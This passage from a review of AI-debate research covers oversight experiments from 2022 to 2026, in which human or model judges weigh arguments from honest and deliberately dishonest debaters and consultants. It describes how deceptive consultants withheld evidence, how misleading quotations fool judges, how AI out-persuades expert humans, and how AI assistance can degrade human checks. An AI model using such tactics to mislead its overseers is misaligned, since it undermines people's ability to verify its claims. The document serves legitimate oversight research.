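| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

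Votes from more confident people counted for more. With or without voting, people using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, but fell short of the published estimates for experts and for readers with unlimited time.

Participants found ways to test the model and learned to trust it on facts more than on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, they asked whether each option was true or false and cleared the conversation between questions. The model tended to stay consistent with its earlier answers, so asking in a new conversation could reveal an earlier mistake. OpenAI's cross-examination rule uses much the same method. On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and searched the story to see whether they were real.

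These methods suggest that Parrish's judges might have done better if they could have asked questions, but the comparison cannot show this because the experiments differed in many other ways, including the number of options and the judges' incentives.

Using the model also raised people's average confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. For 84 of the MMLU questions, the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they did not know enough to challenge them.

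The researchers revealed the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do when supervising an AI that knows more than any expert. This feedback probably explains little of the gain, because participants' accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points between the first and second halves of the questions. They also answered the unaided questions last, so any practice should have helped them most when they worked alone.

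The experiment is evidence that people can supervise a model to some extent on questions they struggle to answer themselves. Its final results include only eight people, all answering multiple-choice questions. Bowman and colleagues do not think chatting with a model would be enough to oversee much more capable systems.

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment heard from one model with no opponent, so the results are not evidence about debate. Anthropic had trained that model to be helpful, and nobody assigned it a wrong answer to defend. A model trying to deceive the judge might avoid the inconsistencies that expose accidental mistakes. Bowman and colleagues listed debate among the methods that still needed testing. They expected it to be harder for human participants, because even a normally helpful model would sometimes have to make the strongest case for a wrong answer.

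## New York University's debate-team experiment, 2023

After two null results, the New York University group changed most of its design. Judges could no longer open the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they heard from one expert. The paper describes this as the first demonstration that debate helps judges find the truth on a realistic task.

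Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's competitive debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They worked from February to August 2023, although some joined or left during that time.

### How a session ran

The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY, a collection of reading questions the group had used in 2022. The researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that required more than a sentence or two of the story to answer. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers of the full story had most often called the best decoy. The stories were science fiction, so outside knowledge was little help, and they averaged about 28,000 characters. In 91%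 of debates, the judge started out giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

A debate went as follows.

1. The judge reads the question and gives a probability for each answer.
2. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, and up to 250 of these can be quotations. The software highlights real quotations in yellow, so the judge knows that they are word for word.
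3. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The judge either stops or asks for another round, in which the debaters reply one after the other. The judge sees the replies only when both are ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs.

Judges could ask questions because of problems seen in pilots in late 2022. Without questions, judges stayed confused about basic points, as in OpenAI's debate about P and BPP, and debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered an objection. Honest debaters also ended debates too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been.

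Michael and colleagues published a debate that illustrates the judge's role. It is about a story in which a Russian spy, Pashkov, sells small arms to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plan. The dishonest debater argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

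After the opening statements, the judge assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer, having overlooked a quotation about the weapons. The honest debater pointed out the quotation, and the judge moved to 60% for the correct answer but asked exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car, and noted that Pashkov's remark to them comes earlier in the story. The judge finished at 99% for the correct answer. In a session on the same question with only a dishonest expert, the judge did not reach the correct answer. The researchers picked this example to show the contrast, so it is not typical evidence.

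OpenAI had told its judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest and to rule against anyone they caught lying. The New York judges only had to estimate which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Michael and colleagues avoided the stricter rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and a judge can't always tell whether someone has lied. Judges still tended to turn sharply against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This could go wrong, for example when a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. At least one honest debater also lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

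### Consultancy as a worst case

The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge talked to one expert who had read the story. The experimenters assigned this consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The judge saw both answers and knew which one the consultant was defending, but not whether it was correct. Consultants had twice the space of a single debater, so a round of consultancy could contain as much argument and quotation as a round of debate.

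Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person also assesses a single system with no opponent to challenge it. Ordinary training might produce deception as a side effect, but the experimenters told consultants to deceive in half the sessions. This even split also meant that guessing would give 50% accuracy in both conditions.

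Consultants could not deceive judges simply by saying nothing, because refusing to answer would have looked suspicious. Judges learned to ask for the lines surrounding a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned. Some judges argued for the other answer themselves and watched how the consultant tried to refute it. Dishonest consultants learned to appear cooperative. When a judge asked for evidence against their answer, they could say that the story contained none.

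### Scoring the judge

Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their results, but they competed on a leaderboard for the highest average score. The score for each session was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the penalty for extra rounds, complete confidence in the correct answer scores 0 and a 50% guess scores −1. A judge who gives the correct answer only 1% scores about −6.6. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe.

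The penalty exists because debaters could otherwise keep quoting until the judge had read the whole story. Suppose a judge is 80% confident and well calibrated, meaning that answers they hold with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If they stop now, their expected score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or about −0.72. Another round lowers the score by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to raise their score before that penalty to at least −0.67 or so. That is the same improvement as a calibrated judge's confidence rising from 80% to about 82.4%.

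Another round can improve the judge's expected score, even after the penalty, when it might make the judge less sure. For example, it might have a three in four chance of raising the judge's confidence to 90% and a one in four chance of lowering it to 50%. The expected score after the penalty is then about −0.65, which is better than the expected score from stopping.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to their answer at the end of the debate. The scoring did not penalize longer debates, because a penalty would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

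### Accuracy, effort and confidence

The researchers collected 413 sessions, including some in which OpenAI's GPT-4 argued in place of people. All the judges were human.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
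| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When humans argued, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

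Some of the questions were faulty, so even a perfect judge would not have scored 100%. After each session, debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They thought it was wrong in about 3% of cases and that the two answers were evenly balanced in 10%. Counting each balanced question as a coin toss, the researchers estimated a ceiling on accuracy of about 92.5%. The true ceiling could be higher, because people can sometimes guess which answer a question's writer had in mind even when they disagree with it.

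The scores are less impressive than the accuracy figures. A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. This is partly because extra rounds lower the score and partly because the scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Compared with guessing 50%, one verdict that gives the correct answer only 1% loses more points than five almost certain, correct verdicts gain.

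Judges also made such mistakes in debate. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the group's work, Bowman (2023) said that judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions.

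Individual judges differed widely in accuracy. The better half were all at least 90% accurate in human debates. The top two, Julian Michael and David Rein, had helped design the experiment, and they made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

### When GPT-4 argued

Debate had no detectable advantage over a single consultant when GPT-4 supplied the arguments. GPT-4 included less than half as many new quotations as human debaters did, and 35% of the quoted text in its debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates. Judges also rated it much worse than human debaters at answering its opponent. A debater that does not answer its opponent gives the judge little more than a single consultant would.

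GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Judges could often expose the deception by asking about the other answer or requesting a summary of the whole story. When the consultant was honest, there was no deception to find, so the judge could remain in doubt. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have deceived poorly partly because OpenAI trained it to be helpful and honest, and that better prompts might have made it more persuasive.

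### Where judges went wrong

The researchers read every human session that ended with a wrong verdict (24 debates and 25 consultancies) and labelled each mistake with one or more causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not present important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
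| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the other debater | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The question or its official answer was wrong | 13% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52% |

More than half the mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant withheld information and nobody else was there to reveal it. A judge can ask for more, but only if they know what to ask about. In debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

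Several causes of mistakes in debate look easier to fix. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring one more round in both situations. They had set the penalty for continuing low enough that stopping early should rarely have been worthwhile, but they suspect that the effort of judging another round also discouraged judges from continuing.

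Michael and colleagues argue that these findings support assumption 4, that more skilled debaters make the judge more accurate. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised the judge's accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. The most common problem in lost debates was that the honest debater failed to use the available evidence, and a better debater would make that mistake less often.

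This is weak support. Neither of those changes was statistically significant on its own, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could easily explain even the contrast between them. GPT-4 and the students also differed in more than skill, since GPT-4's training may have discouraged it from lying. The error analysis starts from debates that the honest side lost, so it turns up honest debaters' missed opportunities. Dishonest debaters must have missed some too in the 130 debates they lost, but Michael and colleagues say that these are hard to identify. To find one, someone would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters never found.

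### How firm is the ten-point gain?

The difference between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant. One more wrong verdict in debate would have raised p to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With samples of this size, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers had expected this comparison to show a clear difference, so they did not single it out afterwards as the best of several results. They made no statistical correction for testing the other comparisons.

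The team also introduced the conditions at different times. It began debates between people in February, developed consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July, by which time some participants had changed. Judges therefore had months of practice with debate before they met a consultant. Their general experience may have helped them in consultancy, but they were still learning how to question a consultant when the team collected the data. Michael and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill to test whether the mix of judges could explain the result. The gap between debate and consultancy remained (p = 0.0487).

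A third of the participants were researchers on the project, who knew what the experiment was meant to test. Michael and Rein judged 36 debates and were right in all of them, while the other judges were right in 94 of 118, or about 80%. Nobody could see who else was in a session until it was over, which limits favouritism but doesn't stop people from trying harder in one format. All the judges also had experience as debaters, learned the correct answer after each session and discussed their mistakes as a group. The result shows what trained and motivated judges can do, and Irving and Askell had always expected developers to select and train judges. But it is weak evidence of how well the crowdworkers who usually rate AI output would judge debates.

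Consultancy is a demanding test of honesty but an unrealistic model of an AI assistant, because most assistants are right more than half the time. The figures imply that judges reached the correct answer in about 88% of sessions with honest consultants and 60% of sessions with dishonest ones. If consultants had defended the correct answer in 80% of sessions and judges had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 82%, almost the same as in debate. The 10-point gain over consultancy therefore doesn't show how much debate would improve on current training.

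The baseline isolates the cases that worry safety researchers most, in which a capable system argues for something false. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called the result evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but cautioned that it came from only one domain. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a consultant that chooses its own answer. Michael agreed that this was more realistic in some ways but still wanted tests of the adversarial case.

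### Why the 2022 trials found nothing

The 2022 and 2023 experiments used the same collection of questions but differed in almost everything else.

| | Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds in April and up to ten minutes in October | Only the quotations debaters chose |
| Length of debate | One argument each, with one reply in October | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
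| Judge's questions | None | After every round |
| Debaters | Freelance writers who had finished before judging began | Mostly competitive debaters, who could respond to the judge |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers in April, 16 selected freelancers in October | Participants who also debated and reviewed their mistakes |
| Baseline | The story with quotations, and in April also the story alone | Consultancy |
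| Effect of debate on accuracy | No benefit found | 10 points higher |

Michael and colleagues give three likely reasons for the different result. Their debaters always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie, whereas the writers in 2022 knew when the exchange would end. Judges could ask about whatever still confused them. Judges also had to rely on the debate because the story was hidden, whereas some judges in the April trial by Parrish and colleagues had ignored the arguments. The experiment changed all these features at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

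The change of baseline may matter just as much. In the 2022 trials, arguments did not help judges who already had quotations chosen by both sides. In 2023, judges in the baseline condition had quotations from only one side. Debate could have won because each debater quoted what the other left out, with the arguments adding little. Missing evidence was the main cause of error in consultancy, which fits this explanation.

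Michael and colleagues prefer a different explanation: a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent could have refuted it but did not, so debaters need less direct evidence. They point out that consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet judges learned less from consultants. Testing this explanation would require another condition, in which judges see quotations from both sides but no arguments. Judges did best with that material in April 2022, but the 2023 experiment did not include it. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that arguments add anything to well-chosen evidence.

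### The dispute over standards

When the paper appeared, a reader called it a negative result in disguise because the gain was so small. Michael disagreed, noting that each human debate took about two hours, so the sample was bound to be small. The information gap was also small, since a story takes only about half an hour to read, and he expected debate to help more when experts know much more than the judge. He added that consultancy is a strong baseline when a persistent judge can ask unlimited questions, so debate's saving in effort should count alongside its gain in accuracy.

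The researchers disagreed about how much better judges could become. Rein thought more careful judges could reach 90% accuracy or higher, because many of the mistakes in debate were simple. Bowman was more worried. The students had come in for several hours a week over several months and had often discussed how to judge carefully, but their accuracy was still well short of perfect. He saw no easy way left to make the method really robust. He also asked whether people have blind spots that persist despite repeated correction, and said there was little evidence either way.

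In her 2025 comment on prover-estimator debate, Barnes preferred very high reliability from well-trained judges to a statistically significant gain over a baseline. She objected that such gains take many debates to show, and the New York figures support this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points, an experiment needs roughly 250 sessions in each condition. At two hours per debate, the debates alone would take about 500 hours. Confirming high reliability takes fewer debates. If judges got 30 debates in a row right, their true accuracy would very probably be above 90%, since a judge with 90% accuracy would do this only about 4% of the time. Michael and Rein's 36 correct verdicts would pass such a test, but the two were identified afterwards as the best of many judges. A fair test would have to choose the judges first.

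Irving replied that he had made the same point to his colleague Jacob Pfau a few weeks earlier. He thought the high standard of Barnes's work at OpenAI set it apart from some of the experiments that followed, and he asked her and Pfau to design new human experiments together. The New York experiment does not resolve his other worry, that later studies were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues report no significant trouble with such arguments, but their questions gave debaters little chance to make them, because a few quotations could usually settle the dispute.

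The 2023 experiment comes closer to meeting Barnes's standard than the 2022 trials did. Its judges had training and could take as long as they needed, but they still fell short of the 90% that OpenAI had wanted, even though any of them could have answered the questions after half an hour with the story. Even if the judges had scored 95%, experimenters would still need a baseline showing how well they would have done with the same quotations and no debate.

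## Human judges and AI debaters, 2024 to 2026

In the 2019 plan, people would take the place of AI debaters only until AI could debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made that switch on a large scale in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using language models to argue both sides. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

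### How the AI debates worked

Khan and colleagues kept the New York team's hidden-text setup, with similarly filtered questions about QuALITY's science fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the most capable models available, argued for three rounds. In each round, both wrote up to 150 words at the same time, after seeing the earlier rounds. Software again showed the judge which quotations were genuine. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so transcripts in both formats were limited to 900 words.

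Khan and colleagues tested static and interactive versions of each format. In a static debate the judge only reads the finished transcript, while in an interactive debate the judge can question either side between rounds. Static consultancy still needs someone to question the consultant, so GPT-4-Turbo did this and a human judge then read the conversation.

To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story, compared each version with a placeholder statement in which the opponent said only that their own answer was best. The debater then used the version that this copy found most persuasive. The procedure rewards persuasion without checking for truth, as training by self-play would. However, it selected arguments that persuade a language model, so it did not target weaknesses peculiar to people.

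The debaters also sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer, which made the judge's task trivial. Khan and colleagues rewrote the instructions to discourage this and chose wrong answers that a debater could plausibly defend.

Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, had described its own debate project in autumn 2023. Unlike in the 2018 proposal, the judge would weigh the whole exchange instead of settling one narrow claim, and would train on questions with known answers. A debate could also end undecided if neither side made a complete case, so an obfuscated argument would not force a verdict. Anthropic accepted that some questions might then be impossible to resolve or require a lot of resources. Its first experiments used a language model as the judge and gave each debater a single statement, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. It listed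 experiments with people among its next steps.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a crowdwork platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the recruits judged 24 easier questions and saw the correct answer after each. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then dropped nine of the recruits.

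The researchers removed judges whose verdicts agreed least with the others' and judges whose written explanations were poor. They did not select by accuracy, because a selection method for real oversight has to work where nobody knows the answers. When they checked afterwards, ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

Irving and Askell had asked in 2019 whether such a test was possible, and it was on this task. But the test depends on judges making different mistakes. If most judges shared a false belief, selecting for agreement would remove the few who did not hold it.

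Khan and colleagues also tried to teach the judges to state their confidence accurately. They first showed judges a score designed to reward honest probabilities, but many concluded that the best tactic was to always be as confident as possible. The researchers then hid the score and had everyone complete a calibration exercise instead. Unlike judges in the New York experiment, these judges never learned during the main test whether they had been right.

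### How accurate the judges were

The margins in this table are rough 95% intervals, calculated as if every verdict were independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same people judged the same questions repeatedly.

| What judges saw | Accuracy | Approximate margin | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | ±4 points | 480, on 24 questions |
| Consultancy | 78% | ±4 points | About half of 953, on 47 questions |
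| Debate | 88% | ±3 points | About half of 953, on 47 questions |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear in the static version (p = 0.001) but only just significant in the interactive one (p = 0.048). The 10-point gap matches the one Michael and colleagues found with human debaters, and the same caution about using consultancy as a baseline applies.

Khan and colleagues were surprised to find that judges who could ask questions were no more accurate in debate than judges who could not. Michael and colleagues had suggested judges' questions as one reason their experiment found a benefit and the 2022 trials did not. The new result weakens that explanation, since static debates worked well without them. The static debates still kept the text hidden and let the debaters answer each other over several rounds, so those features remain possible explanations. Asking questions may matter more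 when the judge can misunderstand the dispute, as happened in OpenAI's debate on P and BPP. Khan and colleagues had filtered out debate questions that readers found ambiguous.

Confident verdicts were more reliable. In static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of these were correct. Combining up to six people's verdicts on a question, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. This exceeded the 90% OpenAI's team had wanted, but the material was much easier than OpenAI's physics puzzles. Each person had read a newly generated debate, so combining verdicts reduced the effect of bad debates as well as bad judging. Khan and colleagues could not tell which reduction contributed more to the improvement.

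The researchers read all 161 cases that ended in wrong verdicts. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had used evidence poorly, often by missing a passage that would have settled the question. Inattentive judging contributed to 25% of them. In consultancy, 74% of the mistakes involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The New York team had found much the same pattern with human debaters.

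### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

Khan and colleagues offer the most direct test so far of assumption 4, that more skilled debaters make the judge more accurate. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, and used a model as the judge. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

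1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge found the right answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. Arguing for the correct answer was an advantage, and the advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. These results match the hope behind the 2018 proposal and suggest that having an opponent makes persuasive skill useful.

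There is less evidence from human judges. In one experiment, people gave 519 verdicts on 32 questions after debates and consultancies by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. They were less accurate in these debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. But their accuracy was about the same for both weaker models, which was unexpected given the ratings. GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141, Claude 79 and GPT-3.5 −60. By the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should beat Claude 59% of the time, and Claude should beat GPT-3.5 69% of the time. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

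The trial runs before the main test are another reason for caution. Human judges of static debates were right 86% to 92% of the time in every experiment with GPT-4 models, including the first, in which GPT-4 submitted its first attempt at each argument. Choosing the most persuasive of 16 attempts therefore made no obvious difference to their accuracy, although the questions varied between experiments. Anthropic's project also found no strong link between the debaters' strength and the accuracy of its model judge, even after training the debaters to win.

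Skill in these debates may largely be skill at quoting. Weaker models used more invented or inaccurate quotations, which the software flagged, while stronger ones found longer, genuine passages. Better quoting probably helps the honest side more, because the story contains more evidence for the right answer. On this task, the human results fit assumption 4 for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-Turbo, but they do not show what would happen with debaters trained to persuade human judges. Khan and colleagues also point out that their models' training had encouraged honesty, so a deceptive model might behave differently.

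### What verified quotations contribute

Judges rely heavily on the software that checks quotations. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who cannot see the text could not tell. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can present evidence the judge can verify.

The researchers measured how much arguments and quotations each contributed, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Its accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. The New York experiment had not made this comparison. The researchers still kept the arguments because people find such debates more natural to read, and they did not test human judges on quotations alone. Sixteen of the 21 human judges answered a survey, and 81% of those who answered said they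 relied mostly on the quotations.

Most questions that need debate have no hidden text to quote. Evidence about a scientific claim may be spread over hundreds of publications, and a model may know something without being able to cite a source for it. A correct quotation can also mislead, because the software confirms only that the words occur in the story, not that they mean what the debater claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) treats this as a general weakness of oversight, because a judge can verify a true statement and still accept an interpretation that the debater chose for strategic reasons. In a story, the opponent can often correct the misleading impression by quoting the next paragraph, but this is less reliable when the relevant context is large or disputed.

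### Are AI systems still weaker arguers than people?

In 2023 the New York team found that GPT-4 debated worse than the team's students, and researchers expected results to improve as models learned to argue. By 2026, AI systems were better than expert humans at one part of debating, changing someone's mind in a text conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

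The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Who was persuading | Change in agreement, compared with unrelated chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
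| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Competitive debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was not statistically significant. In a further experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with unrelated chat, the AI raised the donated share by 21.3 percentage points and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6. The AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later.

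The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, persuasion followed the number of claims closely and the number of accurate claims less closely.

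Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). A debate therefore needs the opponent to expose lies, or the judge to have some way of checking claims. The results also support Irving and Askell's worry that human liars are too weak a test, since an AI can produce supporting claims much faster than a person.

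These experiments do not show that AI debaters would mislead a judge. Each participant heard from one side, on a policy question with no agreed answer, and earned nothing for being right. In a debate, an opponent could attack any of the 37 claims, and Khan and colleagues' word limits would have prevented an AI from making so many. The experiments also did not test how well an AI can answer an opponent, which was GPT-4's main weakness in New York. They do show that current systems can argue a side skillfully in conversation, which makes a test with human judges, known answers and an opposing AI more urgent than it was in 2023.

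### Checking facts with AI help

In the studies above, the experimenters controlled what judges could see. People who check AI output for a living can usually search for evidence themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what kind of AI help is useful to them. The researchers asked online workers whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote of workers.

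People were still useful where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the AI's answers for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, higher than the workers or the AI alone.

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI's output on the uncertain sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped workers when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

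One group saw two AI reports with evidence, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, which is close to a debate. These workers did no better than those without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only search results and quotations. The opposing reports stopped workers from trusting the AI when it was wrong, but also removed the benefit when it was right. Perhaps workers ignored the reports. Parrish and colleagues' written arguments had also failed to help in April 2022. In both experiments, neither side could reply to the other, so the results are stronger evidence against presenting two prepared arguments than against debate over several rounds.

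Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the human answers came from workers who saw quotations. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because these workers had often done the task before. In a later round, the same method reached 90.3% with experienced workers who had no help. Quotations no longer improved these workers' accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. A benefit found with beginners may therefore not extend to the trained judges that debate proposals call for.

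Other studies report gains from AI debate on questions where judges already hold beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of COVID-19 claims reached 70.1% accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% afterwards.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a larger follow-up to the DeepMind work, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that help can make people less useful as a check on AI even when it makes them more accurate. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Unaided groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the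 two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

One form of help showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In another, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy changed little, to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini got wrong. When Sonnet's list included the correct answer but the model had ranked another first, people seldom picked the correct one (only 11% of the time on one dataset), even though they could not see the ranking.

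Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the decline. If the help did cause it, an assistant that raises a judge's average score could still weaken oversight, because a human check is most valuable on the items the AI gets wrong. Most debate experiments report only average accuracy. To detect this effect, they would also need to report judges' accuracy on questions that the debaters' own model answers incorrectly.

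## Language models in place of the human judge, 2024 to 2026

Most debate experiments since 2024 have used a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. Irving and Askell's 2019 plan was to study human judges, with people standing in for the AI debaters. The newer experiments use real AI debaters but leave out the human judges.

Researchers replace human judges with language models mainly because models are cheaper and faster. The New York University team needed about six months to collect 413 sessions with human judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million model calls for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which compared several forms of oversight on nine tasks. Training also takes more verdicts than people can easily give. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters in two cycles for *Training Language Models to Win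 Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Each cycle needed roughly 10,000 verdicts, about ten times as many as people gave in Khan and colleagues' main test.

In the Google DeepMind post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that people cannot give quick verdicts on AI work that runs to millions of words or symbols. They expect developers to use current AI systems to judge the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, the model is the intended judge rather than a stand-in for a person, and the open question about people is whether they can audit its verdicts.

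Irving and colleagues had also planned for a model to judge most training debates, but that model would be trained to predict people's verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to this by training GPT-4-Turbo on the verdicts of human judges from the New York experiment and from Khan and colleagues' study. The other experiments described here used ordinary models as judges.

### Debate compared with answering directly

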